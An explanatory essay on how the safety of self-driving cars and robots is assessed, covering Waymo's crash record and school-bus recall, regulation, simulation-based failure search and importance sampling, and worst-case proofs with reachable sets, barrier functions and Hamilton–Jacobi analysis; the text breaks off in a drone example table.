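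A third death occurred after the period covered by the published data. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). The Waymo had been traveling at about 24 miles per hour and slowed before it hit him, according to information from Waymo and the police reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The police said nobody was at fault.

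According to these accounts, which come mostly from Waymo and the police, no Waymo started any of the three crashes. This is reassuring about how the cars drive, but three cases are too few to establish a rate. The crashes also show how much the assessment of a car's safety depends on the definition used. The car in San Francisco satisfied passive safety because it was stationary. The car in Dallas did not, even though it was braking and the police did not blame it. No controller can guarantee that a car travelling at 24 miles per hour will stop in time if somebody else throws a person in front of it.

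Other companies' cars have done worse. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board lists the crash on its page *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. A car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programs.

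### What Waymo knew before it launched

Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver, about 0.5% of the miles needed to test for serious injuries. In May 2025, Kusano and colleagues published the first study to draw statistical conclusions about serious crashes. So for more than four years, nobody could show from the driverless record that the cars caused no more serious injuries than human drivers, and the decision to launch had to rest on other evidence.

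Waymo organizes that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe enough to release. The overall claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers break this claim down by hazard, set acceptance criteria for each, and check every new software or hardware configuration against them. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behavior, and how the company operates the fleet. A separate review examines whether the process is appropriate.

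Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only the software makes, because the crashes all came from human driving.

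Waymo's outline of the safety case refers to metrics, acceptance criteria and test results, but not to mathematical proof. The company says its cars undergo a "formal safety review" before deployment, where "formal" means official. Its engineers may well use formal methods on particular components, but the public evidence for the cars' safety does not depend on those methods.

Waymo also limited the risk by expanding slowly, so an early mistake in the safety case would have affected few cars. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in San Francisco from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

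Supporters of early deployment can point out that if regulators had made Waymo hold back its cars until somebody proved them safe, human drivers would have driven the same miles and had about 55 additional serious crashes. Waymo cites a RAND study that modeled this choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

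I would not treat this as settling the matter, because the 55 crashes are known only in hindsight.

In 2020, neither Waymo nor its regulators could have known from road data that its cars would turn out so much safer. Uber and Cruise also put cars on public streets before their safety could be measured, and in one case a pedestrian died. Judging this approach by Waymo alone leaves out the companies for which it went badly.

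Faults that the reviews missed have also come to light in deployment. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers a May 2026 recall of cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued that recall in June after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The best-documented fault of this kind involves school buses.

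### The school-bus failures

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long included a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature then moved the car forward. The fault arose from the interaction between an old feature and a new one, as with Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' stuttering car.

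The software release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus with its stop arm out. The gradual release had therefore not exposed the problem before most cars had the software. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

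The violations continued. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA asked the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In its email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the regulator also asked whether Waymo would stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A proof that the software always waits for a bus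 with active signals would not have prevented this if the proof assumed that the assistant's answers were correct.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

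The fix could have sharply reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The fault had been on the road for only about two months when Waymo finished correcting it, while the period afterward was much longer and the fleet was driving more. The regulator's text doesn't give the total number of incidents or the number of stopped buses the cars met, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, either because it was incomplete or because the violations had other causes.

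Waymo's crash statistics don't show any of this. Suppose one illegal pass in a thousand seriously injured a child. A hundred passes would then be expected to add only 0.1 serious crashes to a record of three. A fleet can be 95% safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly, if that situation is rare or usually ends without a collision.

Illegal passes of stopped school buses are much easier to measure than deaths. Engineers should count them per encounter with a stopped bus, not per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in a thousand, they need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which they can stage or simulate before release. But engineers have difficulty knowing which behaviors to test. Waymo's engineers had no obvious reason to suspect that better predictions of other drivers would make a car move off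 in front of a school bus.

### What regulators require before release

Under US law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell or operate them without prior approval from NHTSA. These standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, not the quality of driving decisions. NHTSA can investigate afterward and press for a recall. States may add their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless services.

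Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an inquiry into the process and technical data behind the certification the same day, when the cars were already in service. One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to such a car. The inquiry is not a finding that the Cybercab is unsafe or breaks the rules.

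Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles must have each vehicle type approved before it enters service. The manufacturer must give the approval authority a documented safety concept, undergo an audit of its safety management and pass tests. The regulation, as adopted in 2022, suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate through road testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. An authority deciding before launch must therefore assess the rarest harms through simulation, audits and engineering arguments.

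Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle likewise needs government authorization, and the scheme is planned to take full effect in 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's public benchmark, and harder to measure.

The EU and British systems require someone outside the company to examine the safety argument before the car enters public use, which the US federal system does not. Neither requires a mathematical proof of the whole vehicle. Whether an outside examination would have caught the school-bus fault depends on how authorities treat updates, because Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver for about five years when it released the software that introduced the fault.

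## Searching for failures in simulation

A company can use simulation to estimate its vehicle's crash rate before release, but an accurate simulator produces crashes about as rarely as they occur in the real world. If a delivery robot hits someone once in a million street crossings, nearly all of the computing time will go to simulating uneventful crossings. Engineers have developed several ways to spend that time on dangerous situations instead.

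### Plain random sampling

The simplest approach, Monte Carlo sampling, tests random scenarios without steering toward dangerous ones. Engineers specify a probability distribution for everything the surroundings might do, draw a history from it, simulate it, and record whether the system violated its safety property. After N runs, they estimate the failure probability p as the number of failures divided by N.

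*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of this estimate as (1 − p)/(pN). The square root of that is the typical error as a fraction of p. Setting it to 10% gives, for small p:

N ≈ 100/p

The engineers need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs when p is one in a million. With that many runs, the estimate falls within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence requires nearly four times as many runs.

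In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. 2,000 random runs took 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years, or 1,000 machines about eight weeks, and the engineers would have to repeat the runs for every software release.

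### Falsification

In falsification, engineers ignore p and look for a single history that makes the system violate its safety property. They give each run a score that is lower the closer the run came to a violation, then search for histories with lower scores.

For the delivery robot, the score could be the smallest gap between robot and pedestrian while the robot is moving. Suppose the robot stops with 1.2 meters to spare in one run, and the gap shrinks to 0.3 meters in the next, when the pedestrian steps out slightly later. Random sampling records both runs as "no failure", but a falsification program uses the drop in the score to choose its next test, in which the pedestrian steps out even later, and may reach a collision within a few more runs.

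For more complicated rules, Corso and colleagues describe a general score called robustness, which is positive when the system follows the rule, near zero when the system almost breaks it, and negative when the system breaks it. Under one of their rules, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The spare distance in each direction is the actual separation minus the limit. The robustness at each moment is the larger of the two spare distances, and the score for the flight is the lowest value it reaches. Aircraft that are 900 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically have spare distances of 400 and −40 feet, so the score at that moment is 400. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities measured in large numbers can dominate such a score and mislead the search.

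A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a near miss when no small change brings the system closer to failure. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, randomly changes the history and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where a larger setting of β makes the search less likely to accept an increase.

Falsification can also use a score from formal methods. *Formal Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems based on Control Barrier Functions* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that chooses test conditions, such as obstacle positions, to leave a robot as little room as possible to reach its goal safely. The program estimates the robot's objective from recordings of successful runs and does not need to know how its controller works.

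Many of the failures that falsification finds are useless to engineers, who would rather know which failures are likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' method searches for the most likely history that ends in failure. A second program, the adversary, chooses what happens around the vehicle at every step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement. It learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards of three kinds:

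- If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to how far the vehicle was from failing.
- At every other step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, so unlikely events cost it more.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary's total is highest for the most probable failure. Suppose the robot hits a pedestrian who either sprints suddenly, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or hesitates at three successive moments, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The sprint lowers the adversary's total by 9.2 points and the three hesitations lower it by 6.9, so the adversary learns to produce the hesitations, which are ten times as likely.

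The adversary can test software without access to its internals. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

Until recently, researchers applying the method to cars had mostly tested simple academic driving programs. Warner and colleagues were the first to apply it to a commercial driving system, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of a truck. The adversary controlled the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They also tested a method based on a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. This method generates sequences of sensor errors, retrains the model on the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and repeats.

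| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision, after training | Average log-probability of the sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none found | not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The adversary chose the errors to cause crashes, so the 94.6% is not the truck's crash rate. Only the 2,000 random runs give direct evidence of that rate. By the zero-failure rule, they show with 95% confidence only that it is below 0.15% in this scenario.

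In Warner and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model found far likelier failures than adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely ones. They report that the stress-testing adversary tended to settle on a single pattern of errors. When they reduced its penalty for runs without a collision, it found likelier failures but fewer of them. The diffusion model's nine collisions were also useful to engineers, because Warner and colleagues attribute five of them to the planning software. In the other four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could.

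### Importance sampling

Finding a likely failure does not show how often the system fails. Importance sampling can estimate this with far fewer runs than plain sampling. Engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then give each failure less weight to correct for this.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking in 1 crossing out of 10,000, and the robot hits 1 in 100 of those pedestrians. The collision rate is one in a million, so plain sampling would need 100 million runs. Engineers who know how often people step out, but not how often the robot hits them, can proceed as follows:

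1. They change the simulator so that the pedestrian steps out in half of all runs.
2. They divide the real probability by the simulated one to get the weight of each such run, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
3. They simulate 20,000 crossings. The pedestrian steps out in about 10,000 of them, and the robot hits about 100.
4. They add up the weights of the collisions and divide by the number of runs, which gives 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million.

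The estimate still rests on about 100 collisions, so its typical error is still about 10%, but it took 5,000 times fewer runs.

If a history x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the altered simulator, a failure with that history has weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every history that could lead to a failure.

However, an estimate can be correct on average and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the robot also has an unknown camera fault that makes it hit one in a million of the pedestrians who cross normally. The true collision rate is now about two in a million. Only 10,000 of the simulated crossings are normal ones, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never shows up. In that case, the engineers report one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. If the fault does show up, the collision has a weight of about 2 and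 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The average over many experiments is right, but a typical experiment gives about half the true rate, and the engineers can't tell from its results that the estimate is wrong.

Corso and colleagues describe partial remedies, such as limiting the largest weights or combining the estimate with one from plain sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a confidence bound valid for a finite number of runs. These methods make the stated uncertainty more trustworthy, but engineers still can't fix a fault that never appeared in a run.

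### How much faster it is

The best-known measurement of the savings is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated traffic to make dangerous maneuvers when these were most informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to crashes, so they trained only on the critical moments and discarded the other 99% or more.

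On a simulated two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million runs of 400 meters each to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000 runs, or 2,100 times fewer. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take about nine times as many runs with either method. For trips of 25 kilometers, about the length of an average American commute, the reduction was about 940-fold.

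The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic, but the saving was smaller than that because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few with large weights can dominate the total. Plain sampling reached the required precision after about 30 crashes, whereas the weighted method needed about 290.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many. This larger ratio is less certain than the highway result because nobody ran the ordinary tests for comparison. For the highway, they ran 234 million ordinary tests, and the two crash rates agreed.

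Members of the same group later turned the method into a proposed safety test that an outside body could run without access to a company's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a recent version of Autoware in a simulated town. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that crash rate, plain sampling would have needed only about 33,000 simulated miles for 10% precision, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method works on a system as safe as Waymo's.

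The test was more impressive at finding bugs. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so tests of single components or standard scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

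### Statistical model checking

A regulator may need only good evidence that the failure rate is below some limit, rather than an estimate of the rate. Statistical model checking provides such evidence for a simulated system by applying the zero-failure rule to randomly drawn scenarios. With the maximum failure probability ε and the acceptable risk of error δ both set to 1%, the rule requires 459 runs without a failure.

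Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, built this check into training. Their program trains a neural-network controller on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on new random ones. The program adds any scenarios the controller fails to the training set and starts another round. A controller passes only after well over 1,000 consecutive successes.

Curcio and colleagues first applied the check to 25 ready-made controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, taken from a widely used public collection, and 19 failed. Researchers usually judge such controllers by their average score over a handful of runs, which can hide occasional falls. The team's own controllers passed on every task, including versions with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors. However, their method took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors for the humanoid robot, compared with 5 to 20 hours on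 one graphics processor for ordinary methods.

Curcio and colleagues certify with 99% confidence that the humanoid falls or misses its performance target in at most 1% of randomly drawn runs. This is weaker than their claims that the controllers are "formally verified" and that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting position. A delivery robot that failed in 1% of crossings would be intolerable, and certifying a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure. Curcio and colleagues have not yet tried the controllers on physical robots.

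### Whether the simulator is right

In the importance-sampling example, the engineers assumed that one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out without looking. If the real figure is one in 1,000, the robot's collision rate is ten times what they calculated. More simulation would not expose the mistake because every run uses the same assumption, so somebody has to observe real pedestrians to find it.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic model designed to reproduce human behavior accurately. Its drivers follow patterns learned from recordings of real traffic. Crashes are too rare in these recordings to learn from, so the model also includes driver errors. At each step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the frequency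 of each error until the simulated mix of crash types matches police statistics.

The model's human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. I would give this close match limited weight because the researchers had tuned the model to crash data. Different combinations of errors could produce the same totals but put a self-driving car in different kinds of danger. The recordings also mostly show people reacting to other human drivers, and people may react differently to a driverless car.

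Choosing which maneuvers to make more common involves another assumption, because the program judges how dangerous a maneuver is by estimating whether a human-like driver would crash. The driving software still runs in every simulation, so mistakes peculiar to it can show up, but the program isn't designed to make them more likely. Importance sampling would probably miss them, as it would the camera fault in the example.

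Cameras and weather are even harder to simulate. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors, and they tested only daytime driving in dry weather. Feng and colleagues likewise varied only the traffic and the shape of the road. Warner and colleagues included sensor errors but assumed their distribution instead of measuring it. At a distance of 50 meters, for example, the typical error along the road was 2 meters. They treat the assumed distribution as a specification and argue that a truck with more accurate sensors should be at least as safe. That is reasonable if real errors are simply smaller versions of the assumed ones, but a camera dazzled by low sun may be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, which is very unlikely if each error is drawn separately.

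### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may be poor. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, give an example with a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing the road. An adversary rewarded for likely events can learn to choose only those and never cause a crash. Without miss distance to guide them, several standard learning methods found no failure, but another search algorithm did. A team that had used only the standard methods could have wrongly concluded that the car was safe.

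Engineers can try to measure how much of the space of possible histories their tests have covered. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, the size of the largest region that contains no tested history. This works for a few variables, but a pedestrian who chooses among three actions ten times a second has 3⁵⁰ possible histories in five seconds, and any feasible number of runs leaves nearly all of them untested.

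Testers can draw conclusions about untested situations only by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. Part of Liu and colleagues' proposed test tries 14 basic driving skills in selected cases and assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases. This assumption can fail, as it did in their own roundabout bug, where a small change in the vehicles' positions decided whether the car got stuck.

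### Testing the system that will actually drive

Defenders of simulation reply that their methods work on systems no prover can handle. Corso and colleagues cite neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, which are generally too big to verify. Lee and colleagues add that formal verification often requires simplifying the model or checking only part of the system.

The truck and roundabout results support this reply. Both searches ran the real planning software and exposed faults that a proof about a simplified planner might have missed. They also weaken the argument based on the number of possible situations, though finding serious problems can't show that none remain.

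The model used in a proof can also be wrong, so a proof about a simple model may not deserve more weight than a thorough search of the real software. One advantage of proofs is that many need only a limit on each disturbance, not its probability. Engineers may be able to say that the wind on a route will stay below 15 meters per second without knowing how often it reaches 14.

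## Proving safety for every disturbance within a bound

Braking toward a fixed obstacle is about the simplest problem in which a limit on the disturbance is enough to prove safety. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 meters per second and its brakes can slow it at 6 meters per second squared. A downhill slope or a tailwind can reduce that deceleration by up to 1 meter per second squared. A vehicle slowing from speed v at a constant rate a stops within a distance of v²/(2a), so this vehicle needs 8.3 meters without any disturbance and 10 meters if the disturbance stays at its maximum.

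If the software starts to brake when the obstacle is 9 meters away, a steady disturbance above about 0.44 causes a collision. If disturbances that strong occur in one stop in 10,000, a team that makes 1,000 test stops has about a 90% chance of seeing no collisions. The worst-case calculation shows without any test stops that 9 meters is too short, because the vehicle may need 10. It also gives the impact speed at full disturbance, 3.2 meters per second.

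However, the calculation doesn't account for how likely a disturbance is, so it would rule out the gap even if the strong disturbance occurred only once in a billion stops.

### One argument for infinitely many cases

Engineers write this kind of model as x′ = f(x, u, d). The state x is the list of numbers that describe the machine at one moment, and x′ is how fast they change. The control u is what the controller chooses, and the disturbance d may take any value in a set D and change from moment to moment in any way. In the braking example, the state consists of the gap s to the obstacle and the speed v, u lies between 0 and 6, and D contains every value from 0 to 1. Until the vehicle stops, the model is:

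s′ = −v

v′ = −u + d

Infinitely many disturbance histories fit this description. The tailwind may blow steadily, come in gusts or arrive only in the last half second. A short argument covers them all:

1. Because d never exceeds 1, full braking reduces the speed by at least 5 meters per second every second.
2. After t seconds, the speed is therefore at most 10 − 5t, so the vehicle stops within 2 seconds.
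3. It covers at most 10t − 2.5t² meters in t seconds, which comes to 10 meters when t is 2.

These steps hold for any order of gusts. They also hold with letters in place of the numbers, so any vehicle with braking power b and disturbances of at most w stops from speed v within a distance of v²/(2(b − w)), as long as w is smaller than b.

A drone in a crosswind has more variables, and its equations rarely allow such a short argument. Researchers have developed more general methods that a computer can carry out.

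### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains all the states a system could reach under any allowed disturbance. For example, after one second of full braking, a vehicle could be moving at anywhere from 4 to 5 meters per second and have covered 7 to 7.5 meters. If no reachable set from the start of braking to the final stop includes a collision, the vehicle is safe.

The exact set usually takes a lot of computation to find, so programs compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to enclose it. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (Rober, Mahesh and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the larger set stays clear of the danger, so does every real trajectory, whereas if it overlaps the danger, the calculation gives no guarantee, though the system may still be safe.

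In the braking example, a program might store the reachable set after one second as a rectangle, with speeds from 4 to 5 meters per second and distances from 7 to 7.5 meters. The rectangle includes combinations that can't occur, such as a speed of 5 with a distance of 7. A vehicle still moving at 5 meters per second must have been subject to the full disturbance for the whole second, so it has covered exactly 7.5 meters. The rectangle has three times the area of the exact set.

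Time steps cause a similar loss. Suppose a program makes the safe but crude assumption that throughout each step the vehicle keeps the highest speed it could have at the start. The distance the program has to allow for then depends on the length of the steps.

| Time step | Steps in 2 seconds | Distance the program allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 4 | 12.5 meters |
| 0.1 seconds | 20 | 10.5 meters |
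| 0.01 seconds | 200 | 10.05 meters |

With an 11-meter gap, the program with the longest steps can't confirm that the vehicle is safe, although it is. This conservatism comes purely from the calculation and adds to any that comes from assuming the worst wind. Shorter steps let the program confirm safety but require more computing.

These calculations can be fast enough to run during operation for moderately complicated machines. Rober and colleagues computed enclosing sets ten times a second on a small uncrewed boat subject to currents and failing actuators.

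### Barrier functions

One can prove safety without calculating where the vehicle will go. The proof requires a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, and must show that the controller can always keep h from falling below zero. The states where h is zero or more form a safe set, meaning that some controller can keep the system inside it under every allowed disturbance.

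The requirement is that in each state of the set, for some u and every d:

∇h · f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. So h can fall quickly when it is large, but only more slowly as it approaches zero, and it cannot fall once it reaches zero. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) states the condition for every disturbance up to a bound w and calls a function that meets it a robust control barrier function.

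For the braking vehicle, a good choice is the gap minus the worst-case stopping distance:

h = s − v²/10

The rate of change of h is −v + v(u − d)/5. With full braking, u = 6, it equals v(1 − d)/5, which is never negative when d is at most 1, so the condition holds in every state of the set. At 10 meters per second, h is zero at a gap of 10 meters and −1 at 9 meters, so the state with the 9-meter gap is outside the set.

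Other plausible choices of h fail. If an engineer forgets the disturbance and uses s − v²/12, the rate of change under full braking is −vd/6, which is negative for any positive disturbance, so even a light tailwind could push the vehicle out of the set from its edge. The gap s alone also fails, because the brakes change the speed and affect the gap only later.

Engineers can use the same inequality to build a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could take the system out of the safe set. With α(h) = h and a speed of 10 meters per second, the vehicle must brake at no less than 6 − h/2 meters per second squared. It can still coast at a gap of 22 meters, but it must brake with at least 1 meter per second squared at 20 meters, 3.5 at 15 meters, and the full 6 at 10 meters. If α is five times as large, the filter requires no braking until the gap shrinks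 to 12.4 meters, and the required braking then rises sharply. Both versions are safe in the model, but passengers would prefer the more gradual braking of the first.

*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version of this kind of filter, which picks the permitted action closest to the one the main software proposed. For many machines, this is an optimization problem small enough for a computer to solve at every control step.

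The difficulty is finding h. Tonkens and colleagues call the systematic construction of valid barrier functions for general nonlinear systems an open problem. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* also points out that failing to find a valid certificate for a nonlinear system does not show whether the system is safe.

Covering every d can also be difficult. In the braking example the worst disturbance is the largest one, but *Safety on the Fly* (2024) describes finding the worst case as generally intractable. Its method samples disturbance histories and uses the worst of those. That may work well in practice, but the sample could miss a harmful history, just as testing can.

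### A game against the wind

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis computes the best possible h by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The controller tries to keep the vehicle as far from the obstacle as it can, while the opponent always picks the worst wind within D to bring them together. If the controller can prevent a collision against this opponent, it can prevent one in any wind that stays within D.

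The calculation runs backward in time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version with discrete steps:

V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state, k + 1) )

Here ℓ(x) is the safety margin in state x, which is the gap in the braking example. At the last step, the value V is the margin. One step earlier, the program finds, for each control, the disturbance that makes the next value lowest, and keeps the control for which this lowest value is highest. It then stores the smaller of that value and the current margin. When it has worked back to the start, V is the smallest margin that will occur under the best control and the worst disturbance.

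For the braking vehicle, the controller's best move is always full braking, and the opponent's best move is always a disturbance of 1. The result is V = s − v²/10, the same function as the barrier above. At a gap of 9 meters, V is −1 because the vehicle would need another meter to stop. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses this connection more generally to build barrier functions from Hamilton–Jacobi values, so a team that can compute V doesn't have to guess h.

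In the game that Choi and colleagues use, the disturbance can depend on the controller's current action but not on its later ones. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) makes the same assumption and adds that the controller acts without information about the current disturbance. These assumptions favor the disturbance, so a guarantee proved under them also covers a gust that arrives at the worst possible moment.

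The game must also cover enough time for the vehicle to come to rest or reach some other state in which it can stay safe. If the program computes only one second ahead, a vehicle 9 meters from the obstacle seems safe because it travels at most 7.5 meters in that time, but it collides after 1.37 seconds.

A negative V means that the disturbance could force a crash whatever the controller does, not that a crash will happen. From 9 meters, for example, the vehicle still stops in time in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

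### How the cost grows

When V has no simple formula, programs compute it on a grid by dividing the range of each variable into points and storing a value for every combination. With 100 points per variable, the braking vehicle's two variables require 10,000 values. Four variables require 10⁸ values, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each, and six require 10¹², or 4 terabytes. A standard model of a four-rotor drone has 13 variables and would require 10²⁶ values. Tonkens and colleagues consider grids unsuitable for systems with more than five or six variables.

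Better hardware has made small problems much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, present a program for graphics processors that solves a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds. Earlier work typically took minutes to hours per case, so engineers computed V once and stored it. A robot that recomputes V many times a second can instead use a new D whenever conditions change. Weekly and Bayen write that where the disturbances, obstacles or dynamics aren't known in advance, "a stale offline BRT is a stale safety guarantee". (BRT stands for backward reachable tube, the set of states where V is zero or negative.)

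That result used only 31 points per variable, or about a million in total. Even if the time per point stayed the same, six variables with 100 points each would take almost five hours, and the actual time would be longer because finer grids also need shorter time steps. A faster processor therefore lets engineers handle perhaps one or two more variables.

A grid solution isn't exact either. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that finer grids are more accurate but that it is hard to predict how fine a grid needs to be. Weekly and Bayen's program reproduced a standard reference solution to within 0.04%. This is reassuring for that problem, but states near the boundary between safe and unsafe still need some margin.

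### A drone among tall buildings

Even a perfect calculation can make a machine useless if D is too pessimistic. Tonkens and colleagues simulated a drone that had to visit ten goals in a city where the wind grew stronger toward the bottom of the streets. The drone could always stay safe above the buildings. They flew 50 missions with each of several filters and counted those that ended in a safety violation.

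| What the filter assumed about the wind | How engineers obtained V | Missions with a violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible wind everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Wind stays as last measured | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
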